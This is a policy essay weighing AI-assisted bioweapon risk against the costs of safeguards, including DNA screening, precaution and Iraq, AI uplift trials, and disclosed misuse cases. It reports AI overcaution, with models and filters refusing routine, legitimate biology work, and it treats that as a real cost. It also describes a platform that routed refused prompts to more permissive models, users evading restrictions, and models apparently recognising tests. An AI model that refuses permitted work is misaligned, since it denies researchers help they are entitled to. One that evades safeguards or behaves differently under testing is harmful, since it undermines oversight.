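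Floyd classes measures under new laws as ordinary politics if the laws are compatible with normal conduct and don't involve the military or traditional security agencies. Compulsory screening would easily meet both conditions. A legislature could therefore require it without first finding that there is an existential threat, and could amend or repeal the law in the usual way.

In the United States, a 2024 federal framework required only recipients of federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Dario Amodei was still calling for compulsory screening in January 2026. The forecasters surveyed by Williams and colleagues judged screening only as part of a package of safeguards, so their answers don't show how much of the benefit would come from screening.

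Suppliers would have to pay for software and for staff to examine doubtful orders. Researchers would sometimes wait longer for harmless DNA that resembled something dangerous. The decision rule gives a rough limit on the acceptable cost. Suppose screening removed a tenth of the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, with each life valued at $8.75 million.

| Yearly risk | Expected deaths averted | Highest worthwhile yearly cost |
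|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.5 | About $4.4 million |
| 0.3% | 30 | About $263 million |
| 1% | 100 | $875 million |

The first and last rows come from the people who forecast the results of the laboratory trial with novices. The most sceptical quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less, and the most worried quarter put it at 1% or more. The assumption that screening would remove a tenth of the risk is only an illustration. An attacker might evade screening by splitting an order between suppliers, buying from a country without the rule, or using a new design that resembles no known pathogen. Screening may therefore not be worthwhile on every view of the threat, and someone in the most sceptical quarter could reasonably oppose an expensive system.

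But doubts about AI do not by themselves put a person in that quarter. The forecasts covered all epidemics caused by people, whether or not AI was involved. Someone who thinks chatbots are useless to terrorists may still believe that a trained virologist could start an epidemic, and screening would obstruct that virologist too. So Smith and Wilke could both support the measure while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

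Screening also matters to Floyd's last-resort condition. A government that had never enforced screening could hardly say that ordinary measures had failed and that it now had to seize data centers. Critics who think such emergency measures are unjustified also have a reason to support screening, because a working system would make them harder to defend.

### Why many useful steps do not concern AI

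Several experts who disagree about the danger recommend defences that have little to do with AI. Wilke favours cleaner indoor air, and Ouagrham-Gormley favours export controls. Amodei, who is far more worried than either, also wants better defences against disease.

Their proposals focus on steps that AI does not remove. An attacker still has to obtain materials, grow a pathogen and release it, whatever helped with the design. If the attack succeeds, doctors need much the same equipment to detect and treat the disease as they would if the virus had come from a bat or a laboratory accident. Clean air can protect people even if nobody identifies the virus in time.

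These measures also act on the whole risk, while a chatbot safeguard acts only on the part that chatbots add. If AI adds nothing to the baseline risk of 0.3% a year, a perfect chatbot safeguard saves nobody, but a general defence that removes a tenth of the risk averts 30 expected deaths a year.

The comparison changes if AI adds a lot to the risk. Williams and colleagues' experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched top virologists. If the whole increase came from AI models that developers could control, safeguards that removed half of it would avert 600 expected deaths a year, and the general defence would avert 150. A government would then have good reason to pay for both. It could start on the general defences straight away, but it would need to know how much AI helps an attacker to decide how much more to spend on AI safeguards.

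## Whether the argument from unequal costs reproduces threat inflation

AI companies already refuse many questions about biology without knowing how much their models would help an attacker. They reason that false reassurance could do far more harm than a false alarm. A sceptic may suspect that this only gives threat inflation a new argument. Evidence could refute an exaggerated claim about the danger, but people who argue from unequal costs can concede that the danger is improbable and still ask for the same measures.

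### Caution can also cost lives

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including precaution, because each carries risks. A regulator who keeps a new medicine off the market until it is certainly safe protects some people from side effects, but others may die of the disease it treats in the meantime. If AI helps scientists develop medicines, refusing to help them could do similar harm.

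The obvious reply is to count both costs. As Aradau and van Munster note in *Governing terrorism through risk* (2007), most people trace the precautionary principle to the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious environmental damage. Judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires knowing its cost, which is why the decision rule for precaution, p × e × L > C, includes C. But this reply depends on a good estimate of C, and the evidence on the cost of AI safeguards is patchy.

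Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but accepted it because the consequences of misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that diverted about 85% fewer biology requests in its tests, so patients can now ask about their lab results and students about their coursework. The new classifier still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic admits that professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use Fable 5 for their work.

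Other companies' models refuse legitimate work too. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of an AI model and the software that runs it as an agent, using 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hidden hazard. One routine task asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as a scientist developing an antivenom might. One hazardous task asks for help producing a protein that only an attached file reveals to be toxic. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from filters that block a request before the model can reason about it, apparently in response to alarming words.

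A high refusal rate is also a poor sign of good judgement. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models, whose refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was best at distinguishing harmless prompts from risky ones, although six other models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at this than earlier versions of Opus, and no better at detecting risky prompts. Both benchmarks come from companies that work with AI in biology and would gain from looser filters, but their results are consistent with other reports. Teran (2026) writes in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that expert interviews suggest safeguards often restrict beneficial use. OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

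None of these sources measures how long anyone has had to wait for a medicine. A refusal may delay a scientist by one minute or stall a project. If a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year and AI safeguards delayed it by a month, about 830 people would die who could have lived. That is nearly as many as the 850 expected deaths that the package of safeguards would avert in a year in Williams and colleagues' influenza scenario. No one has shown that a filter has delayed any drug by a month, or ruled it out.

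The best answer to Sunstein's objection is to reduce the burden of safeguards while keeping most of the protection. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a set of test prompts that includes questions a model should answer for verified researchers but not for the public, and 144 harmless questions on nearby topics that it should always answer. OpenAI offers a less restricted service to vetted institutions, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that life scientists can apply for advanced capabilities. This kind of access helps established laboratories most. OpenAI's programme is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, so a small laboratory or an amateur may get nothing from it.

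### A loss so large that any probability will do

The decision rule can also seem to justify any measure, because the larger the possible loss, the lower the probability needed to make a measure worthwhile. Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger keeps raising the offer until handing over the wallet seems worthwhile even if there is only a minute chance that he is honest.

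Human extinction can have the same role as the mugger's offer in Pascal's mugging. If each life is valued at $8.75 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $70 quadrillion. A measure that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would then be worthwhile if the yearly probability of extinction were above about one in 35 million, but nobody has evidence that could distinguish that probability from one in 35 billion.

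A forecaster's track record doesn't help us judge such small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other never goes below 1%. The second forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Yet under one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident of showing that the first was better.

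The case for precaution against epidemics mostly survives this objection because it uses much larger probabilities. Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or about one in 330, and homeowners routinely insure against fires that are no more likely. The loss is also limited, so although 100,000 deaths would be terrible, they could not justify unlimited spending.

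Both sides can also appeal to an enormous imagined loss. Somebody could argue that restricting AI in biology might prevent the discovery of the one vaccine that would have saved humanity. If neither story has evidence behind it, neither gives a government a reason to act.

The objection is stronger against Dario Amodei's example of mirror life. Scientists have explained how mirror bacteria might spread and roughly when somebody might be able to make them, which is far more than the mugger offers, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability. Their explanation seems enough to justify a narrow step that would mean giving up little, such as not making mirror bacteria, but not broad limits on AI, which might mean giving up a great deal.

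### Who supplies the probabilities

Many estimates come from people with a stake in the answer. Amodei sells AI, biosecurity organizations raise money to work on the danger, and people who already worry about a risk are more likely to forecast it. Narayanan and Kapoor make this last point about AI and human extinction, noting that the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which concern about such risks is common. They also point out that one popular scoring method penalizes forecasters without limit for giving zero probability to something that then happens, but hardly penalizes them for overstating a rare danger. A forecaster who has only a vague range therefore has a reason to report the higher end.

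Their deeper complaint is that these probabilities have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of earlier accidents, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from physics and many small impacts. Nobody has comparable data or theory for extinction caused by AI. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of such an extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

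Planners similarly make an attack look more likely than it is when they start a scenario after its least likely step. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, shows that scenarios used to justify buying nuclear weapons usually assume that a leader has already decided to use them. Thomas Schelling, who helped run American war games about the Berlin crisis in 1961, found it extremely hard to keep the crisis going until nuclear war became likely. In other games that did reach nuclear war, the designers had often made the scenario less realistic to suit their clients. A scenario that begins with a skilled attacker who has an AI model and wants to kill millions also takes the decision to attack for granted. Righetti's model of bioterrorism instead estimates separately how many capable people would try.

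However, not all of these interests favour alarm. Anthropic loses customers when it blocks biologists, and the companies behind the refusal benchmarks want AI that does more biology. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, also defends using probabilities for rare events to inform policy. She works at the forecasting website Metaculus, so she has a stake too.

A better defence is that biological forecasts depend partly on things researchers can test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI's progress on specific tasks can be useful, because forecasters soon learn whether they were right. Tests have corrected biological forecasters in this way, showing that they underestimated AI's skill at virology and overestimated how much chatbots would help novices in the laboratory. Errors in both directions are some evidence against a simple bias towards alarm, but the final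 step from laboratory skill to an epidemic remains untested.

A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The essay puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. This is reasonable for a measure as drastic as stopping AI development, but less so for one that does little harm and is easy to reverse.

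The value of the package of safeguards depends heavily on these estimates. If it reduced the risk by only a hundredth as much as the experts expected, it would avert 8.5 expected deaths a year instead of 850, and would be worth up to about $74 million a year instead of $7.4 billion. (The survey's abstract gives a higher starting risk, which would make the expected deaths averted 11 instead of 1,100.)

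| | Yearly risk without safeguards (p) | Share removed (e) | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' estimate | 1.25% | 68% | 850 |
| Attack less likely | 0.0125% | 68% | 8.5 |
| Safeguards less effective | 1.25% | 0.68% | 8.5 |

All three rows assume an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, so false reassurance could be disastrous in each, yet the amount worth spending differs a hundredfold between them. Real forecasters differ by even more, with the most worried quarter putting the risk at least 200 times as high as the most sceptical quarter did. People also disagree about the size of an epidemic, but repeating that it would be far worse than a wasted budget does not settle p or e.

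The second and third rows also require different evidence. Claus Wilke's arguments about the trade-off between lethality and spread bear on p, while e depends partly on whether an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a researcher asking several models how a method for removing human DNA from patients' samples works. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The others answered, including a DeepSeek model that charged five cents and has public weights, so no company can stop people from using it. The answers to one harmless question are weak evidence about dangerous ones, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities unavailable elsewhere. But a filter on one company's model removes less of the risk as freely available models improve.

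Sørensen (2026) gives another reason why e might be low in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*. A trained attacker could ask the same questions about protein structure and purification that legitimate scientists ask every day. A filter that stopped the attacker would have to stop the scientists too, so raising e would also raise C.

### Warnings that wear out

A false alarm may do harm beyond the money spent on it, because people may be slower to believe the next warning. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent tornado warnings had been false.

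The false alarm over Iraq's weapons of mass destruction provides a political example. In August 2013 the British government asked Parliament to support possible military action against Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus. Parliament refused, and the prime minister, David Cameron, acknowledged that the Iraq war had poisoned public opinion. United Nations inspectors confirmed the following month that the attack involved the nerve agent sarin. Members of Parliament could have believed the reports and still doubted that bombing would help, but the false alarm over Iraq made the case for action harder to argue.

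People who warn about biological attacks have already lost some credibility. In December 2008, a commission set up by Congress said terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. No mass-casualty biological attack followed. A forecast of slightly more than 50% should fail nearly half the time, so this failure doesn't show that the commission was careless. But many people will remember only that experts predicted an attack and it didn't happen.

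This is a reason to include lost trust in C, and to state a probability rather than predict a disaster. It is a weaker objection to measures that don't rely on public alarm. A company can screen synthetic DNA orders for decades without asking the public to believe an attack is near.

AI filters are different because their users notice every false alarm. The researcher at bede.im reports that Claude once refused to explain what a k-mer is, which is just a short stretch of a DNA sequence. Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer quoted in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, calls his daily experience with frontier AI "one of frustration". When scientists switch to open models in response, the companies that monitor for misuse can no longer see what they do.

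### Precaution without an end

Aradau and van Munster object on more political grounds. They argue that precaution became a way of governing after September 2001. Insurers estimate how often a danger occurs and spread the cost. But when officials think that an attack could be catastrophic and that nobody can calculate its likelihood, they plan for the worst case, treat any remaining risk as unacceptable and shift the burden of proof to the people they suspect.

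A lack of evidence then becomes a reason to do more. An official report on the London bombings of July 2005 found that nothing had marked out the four bombers beforehand. If an attacker can look like anyone, the authorities have a reason to watch everyone. Finding nothing suspicious about a person no longer proves much, so no discovery could show that the surveillance had become unnecessary.

Parts of the response to AI fit this description. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off several users without knowing whether they meant harm. The users had evaded geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work, so Anthropic had good reason to be suspicious. But it is hard to say what evidence could clear such users, since a vaccine project and a weapons project may need the same experiments.

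Governments can act in the same way. In June 2026, American officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models after hearing that users could bypass the safeguards on one of them. The concern was cyberattacks rather than biology. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), policy researchers and industry critics said the United States was regulating advanced AI through emergency intervention instead of a clear process.

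However, the government later lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, and Anthropic relaxed the model's biology filter, so precautions can end or at least be reduced. Neither case fully answers the objection. Anthropic relaxed the filter because it had built a more precise one, not because it had found that the danger was smaller. And the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that when the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, the company complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

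The decision rule differs from the attitude that Aradau and van Munster describe, because it does not aim at zero risk. If p or e falls far enough, the measure is no longer worth its cost. But the rule doesn't require anyone to recalculate, so an official can use it once to start a programme that then continues just as Aradau and van Munster fear.

### Iraq and the one percent doctrine

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows how badly an argument from unequal costs can go wrong. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as though it were certain. Suskind argues that this reasoning shaped the government's later decisions, including the invasion of Iraq.

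Tony Blair, the British prime minister, defended the war in similar terms in a 2004 speech that Aradau and van Munster quote. He granted that intelligence is not hard fact, then asked critics whether they would prefer him to act "even if it turns out to be wrong". He also asked how forgiving people would be if the intelligence had been right and he had failed to act. Aradau and van Munster observe that Blair had first relied on the intelligence and only later stressed its uncertainty. The argument from unequal costs thus became more important to his case as the evidence for the threat weakened. His question about forgiveness is also about how much the public would blame a leader, which can differ greatly from how many people a decision would save.

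After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, only some old chemical munitions. The error was in p rather than L. A nuclear or biological attack on a city would have been as terrible as Cheney and Blair feared, but the intelligence overstated the chance that Iraq had the weapons, and Cheney's doctrine made that chance seem unimportant by treating a 1% chance as a certainty.

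Suppose an attack with Iraqi weapons would have killed 100,000 people and an invasion was sure to prevent it. At a probability of 1%, the invasion would save 1,000 expected lives. If officials treat 1% as certainty, it appears to save 100,000. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. On these assumptions, that is more than a hundred times the number of lives the invasion could have been expected to save, and more than it would have saved even if the attack had been certain. The governments also greatly underestimated C, but an honest estimate of p would have left far less room for that mistake.

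They could also have improved their estimate of p before they invaded. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months, not years. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

### Four tests for a precautionary measure

Iraq suggests that people who argue from unequal costs should base their probability on a source others can examine, and should count the harm and expense of the measure they support as well as those of the disaster. They should also set a date for reviewing the measure and say in advance what finding would lead them to end it.

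| Test | Invasion of Iraq | Fable 5's biology filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sourced probability | No: faulty intelligence, and a doctrine that treated 1% as certainty | Partly: Anthropic cites tests of the model but gives no probability of an attack |
| Both costs counted | No: the governments greatly underestimated the cost of war | Partly: Anthropic admits the burden on biologists but doesn't estimate lost research |
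| Review date | No, and nobody could undo the invasion | No date, though Anthropic has already revised the filter |
| Finding that would end it | No: the inspectors' failure to find weapons did not stop the war | None stated |

These tests can't prove that a measure is right or that a threat is exaggerated. A government facing an outbreak may have to act before it has a good estimate. But it can set a review date when it acts, and someone is no longer arguing from evidence if they refuse to name any finding that would change the policy.

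The review date matters especially with AI because estimates go out of date quickly. Forecasters lowered their estimates after chatbots gave novices little help in a 2025 laboratory trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models in that trial often gave wrong advice, but that the advice has since become more accurate. A filter that seemed unnecessary in 2025 might be necessary in 2026. It could also become useless if open models caught up.

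Current policy fails the last test more often than the others. Experts told Teran that the field has produced many evaluations of AI models without first deciding how much risk is acceptable, so nobody knows what policy should follow from a given result. Anthropic could fix this for its own filter by stating in advance which result would change it. For example, it could promise to unblock virology if a trial found that trained biologists got no further with Fable 5 than with the best open model.

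## What the evidence on AI and biological weapons shows so far

A trial comparing trained biologists using Fable 5 with others using an open model would settle only part of the argument about AI and biological weapons, because critics of the warnings make several separate claims and a result that refutes one may not affect another. The dates of the studies also matter a lot, because the models keep improving.

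### The 2024 finding of no immediate risk

The broadest reassurance came in December 2024, when Peppin, Reuel and colleagues concluded in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that current language models and biological design tools "do not pose an immediate risk". They based this on a review of public research and ran no experiments of their own. The review covered two ways AI might help an attacker: a chatbot might help plan the attack, or a design tool might help make a more harmful toxin or pathogen. For each, they described the supposed route to harm, summarized the studies and assessed what these had established.

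Four studies have examined whether chatbots would help people carry out a biological attack. In the first, from 2023, three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they had no comparison group using only the internet, so they could not measure uplift, the help chatbots give beyond what the internet offers. In 2024 RAND included such a group in a study of 45 people, and OpenAI did the same with 100, half of them biologists with doctorates and half undergraduates. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but published too little detail for anyone to judge the result.

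Design tools looked limited as well. Even AlphaFold's predicted protein structures worked less well in drug design than structures determined by experiment. Peppin and colleagues also objected that getting information is only an early step towards an attack, and that nobody had studied how better information affects the later steps.

The review was a fair account of the evidence in 2024, but it is less reassuring than its headline finding suggests. Peppin and colleagues describe the research as immature and often speculative. Such research is as poor a basis for calm as for alarm, and an experiment with 45 people can easily miss a moderate benefit. The finding was also explicitly about current models, which then meant GPT-4 and Claude 3, so a critic who cites it in late 2026 is relying on evidence about models that are several generations old.

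### What changed in 2025

The companies' own assessments shifted within months. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 its ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them, according to the *System card* (2025). In one Anthropic trial, people with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet. In July OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. By December it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of giving novices such help, Transformer reports.

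The two companies had moved from finding no significant benefit to being unable to rule one out. This is a weaker claim than much of the alarm implied, since neither company had found that its models were dangerous. But it undermines "no immediate risk" as a description of what the developers knew, because by mid-2025 they no longer had the evidence to support that claim.

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* that tests had clearly shown its 2025 models to be well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. This doesn't contradict its 2025 decision, which was about people with little training who might recreate a known weapon. A model could be some use to them without being able to teach a virologist anything. For its 2026 models, Anthropic says it can no longer give the same assurance about sophisticated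 users either.

### What the virology test measures

Another common claim is that language models can reproduce textbook knowledge but lack the practical know-how of laboratory workers. SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in spring 2025, to examine this claim. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. The version described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer AI model, has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

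Each question comes with several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. A random guess would be right about once in 16 tries with four statements, and about once in a thousand with ten. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use the internet, but not chatbots or colleagues. They averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, which was better than 94% of the experts.

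The 94% figure ranks o3 against the specialists who took the test, and o3 still got more than half of the questions wrong. Even so, the result counts against the critics' claim. People had assumed that this kind of troubleshooting required years of lab work, but a model trained mostly on text did it better than nearly all of those specialists.

A high score doesn't show that the model would make a beginner dangerous. The questions describe the problem in clear technical terms, which a beginner might be unable to do. A beginner might also fail to notice a wrong answer or lack the skill to act on a right one. The Beam report therefore treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

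Tests like this used to be more useful for ruling out danger. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, makes this point in an article by one of the people who ran the novice trial described below. While models did worse than experts, a company could reasonably argue that they had little to offer an attacker. That argument fails once models do better than experts, but beating experts doesn't show that models are dangerous, so the test is now weak evidence either way. Even a low score would be less reassuring than it once was, because models increasingly seem to recognize when they are being tested.

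### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence for the critics is the largest trial of its kind, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

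The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. They received goals but no instructions, and nobody was allowed to help them. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
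| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference in AI's favour at least as large as the one observed if AI had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its P-value is below 0.05. The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, with a success rate 0.79 times that of the other group (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

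The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's summary for general readers, describes this as a positive trend that did not reach significance. The combined analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose it after the trial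 had ended. But together the two results suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest benefit or none, and that a fivefold benefit is very unlikely.

Several features of the trial may have hidden some of what AI could do. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, although pictures can help a model diagnose a problem. The models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if beginners mainly need to watch someone do the procedure.

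Other features made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory containing the right materials, and they split the process into separate tasks. The 5% to 7% who finished the core tasks did not show they could set up a laboratory or run a whole project. That figure is higher, probably much higher, than the share of novices who could make a dangerous virus.

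More than half of the internet-only group succeeded in growing cells. The researchers had expected this to be hard, since people normally learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor. The result is a problem for critics who rely on tacit knowledge, because specialists had picked cell culture as an example of a skill that requires a teacher. It doesn't contradict Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about the Soviet anthrax plant, which concerns whole organizations and weapons rather than a single skill.

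### Newer models and trained users

The trial tested one group of people using the models available in a single summer. METR reports that four new frontier models came out while it was running, and recommends a new trial about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for the companies concerned, and finding people who can run such a study is apparently the bigger obstacle. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. The advice models give on these tasks has become more accurate since the trial, but that doesn't show that novices can now make better use of it.

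Results are very different for work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biological problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

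The large figure needs some care because the study had only 57 participants, and just ten of them answered most of the written questions. Some participants had experience in getting good answers out of models. More importantly, several of the problem sets, including the virology test, were tests on which AI already does better than experts, so a novice who simply copied the model's answer would count as having gained a great deal. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the participants may have added little and sometimes made the results worse.

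*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, infers from the two studies that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This inference is sensible, and it implies that people who already have laboratory skills may be better placed to use the digital help, because the physical work holds them back less. The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask precise questions and spot bad answers.

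The results for trained people point in the same direction but are limited. In OpenAI's 2024 study, using GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for biologists with doctorates and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a planning exercise described in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates who used AI earned 64% of the available marks, while those with only the internet earned 37%, a statistically significant difference. None of the plans was fully workable. According to Transformer, when Google and Anthropic had experts test Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices.

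All of this evidence concerns plans and answers. By mid-2026 there was apparently no published controlled trial of experienced biologists using AI in a laboratory. According to METR's article, such trials are harder to run than the novice trial because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, and the experiments could themselves produce dangerous knowledge. The novice trial is the critics' best evidence, but it doesn't cover skilled attackers, whom most of Transformer's experts fear more than novices.

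### Viruses designed with AI

Newer evidence has weakened Peppin and colleagues' doubts about design tools more than their doubts about chatbots. In September 2025, King and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute posted *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. The researchers used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for phages resembling a small, well-studied one. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these could kill bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage, a result doctors hope for when treating infections.

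AI can design a working virus, and anyone who flatly denies this is wrong. However, the researchers had a natural template and were experts who could build and test hundreds of candidates. About 95% of their designs failed. They had also excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the models' training data.

By 2026 the discussion had moved on to human viruses, the subject of the GBH report in which Kevin Esvelt warned about evading immunity. But making a working genome is much easier than making a virus that escapes Claus Wilke's trade-off between lethality and spread. The phage experiment doesn't test that trade-off, since it measured growth in bacteria in a dish. A direct test would involve trying to create such a virus, so for as long as Wilke's claim remains true, people will have to judge it on indirect evidence.

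### The misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed

Trials don't show whether anyone is trying to use AI for biological weapons work. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support a biological weapon. It said that, to its knowledge, no company had published evidence of this kind before.

In the first case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Civilian researchers were apparently going to do the work at a military institute. The request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform then began sending the prompts Claude would refuse to more permissive models.

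In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models restricted the researcher to its weakest ones, and the company judged the help limited and mostly clerical. In the third, a customer of an unauthorized reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filter allowed it because the project was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

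The last two cases involved toxins, in projects that the researchers presented largely as drug development. The filters let most of this work through by design, because they are meant to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic does not say that any of these scientists meant harm, and it withholds their names and countries, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation. It also picked the most notable cases it found. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for verified users. It already runs such programmes, so it has some interest in that conclusion.

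The report does not show that AI has helped anyone make a weapon, and Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. But the cases count against the idea that skilled people have no use for these models. Working virologists went to considerable trouble to get access, and the platform's developer built a way around the models' refusals to satisfy such customers.

The cases also complicate April Arnold and Al Mauroni's advice to rank AI below the weapons programmes of existing states. Several of the projects had state support, so an official who followed that advice by watching state laboratories closely would soon have to consider AI too. We can't learn much from the absence of amateurs among the five cases, because a report on the most notable activity would probably leave out a beginner whose clumsy request the filter had refused.

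### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic now judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns known weapons and is much like the ASL-3 threshold the company considered for Opus 4. The higher one concerns new weapons. According to an outside review by MCNAIR, a model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the extremely specialized expertise needed to design and deploy such a weapon.

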